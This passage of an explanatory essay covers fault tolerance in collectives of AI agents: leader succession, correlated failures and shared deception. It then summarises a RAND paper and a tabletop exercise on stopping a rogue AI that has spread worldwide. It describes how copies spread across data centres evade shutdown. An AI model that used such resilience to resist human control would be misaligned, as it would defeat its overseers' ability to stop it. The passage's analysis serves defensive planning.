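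A lead that has only lost its connection causes more trouble than one that has crashed. If the developer replaces it and the connection returns, two leads will give orders, each as if it were in charge. The usual remedy in computing is to number each period of leadership and have every agent ignore orders with an old number. Armies handle the same problem by fixing the order of succession in advance.

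Spare copies are less useful if they all depend on the same thing. Suppose a collective keeps three copies of its database, each unavailable 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will be unavailable only a millionth of the time. But if they are in one building that has no power 0.1% of the time, all three will be unavailable at least a thousandth of the time. Agents can also share a network, a computing supplier and a set of weights. A fault in shared weights affects the lead, its replacement and every worker, however many spare copies there are.

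False information is especially dangerous for copies of one model. Suppose a forged order has a 10% chance of convincing any one of Iran's 31 provincial commanders, and they judge it independently. On average, about three will believe it, and the others can object. If 31 copies see the same order in the same context and always judge alike, there is a 10% chance that all of them will believe it. The average number deceived is the same, but if the copies are deceived, none are left to object. A shared database adds to this danger. ScaleMAS kept working when one agent failed at every step, but a database that spreads one agent's discovery to all the others can also spread false information.

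A developer can reduce the risk by requiring a person or a different model to confirm important orders through a separate channel. Confirmation takes time, so it makes sense for an order to abandon the project but not for one to fix a spelling mistake.

### Stopping a hostile collective

The features that protect a useful collective from accidents would also protect a hostile one from people. Vox points out that today's leading models already run in several data centres, so there is no single computer to switch off. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers an extreme case in which an AI outside human control has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government. It examines three responses with global reach that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice.

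| Response | Intended effect | Cost | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | Destroy the equipment the AI runs on | Massive damage to power and other infrastructure, and a risk of nuclear retaliation | Buildings and modern equipment may protect the electronics |
| Shutting down the internet | Keep the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and other essential services | The internet has too many alternative routes and owners |
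| Releasing specialised AI tools | Take computing power from the hostile AI, or remove it | The tools might themselves escape control | Nobody has built such tools or knows whether they would win |

Shutting down the internet is an attack on links. It might contain the AI but would not remove it, and the attackers would have to organise the rest of the campaign without the internet. An electromagnetic pulse has a similar drawback, since it could leave people less able to respond than the AI.

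Vermeer finds the specialised tools more promising, though still highly speculative. Giving a tool enough freedom to defeat a capable opponent might leave people unable to control it. On the other hand, its owners could give it whole data centres, while a hostile AI might have to rely on computing power from machines it had broken into.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus mostly on prevention and on planning with other countries beforehand. That conclusion covers only his extreme case. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

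*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants had trouble deciding who their opponent was, and they wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought current capabilities were inadequate, and they asked for faster analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan made before any crisis. The exercise measured opinions about an invented attack, so it cannot show which response would work. The difficulty of identifying the opponent was mostly absent from Pape's cases, such as the bombing of Baghdad, where American pilots knew whose headquarters they were attacking.

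Pape's objection is even stronger for a collective of copies, because shutting down its lead would achieve little if another copy could take over. Computing power is harder to replace than a lead, as missiles were for Iran's provincial commands. Vermeer thinks local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, would probably be better than a pulse, but only while authorities still know which machines the agents are running on.
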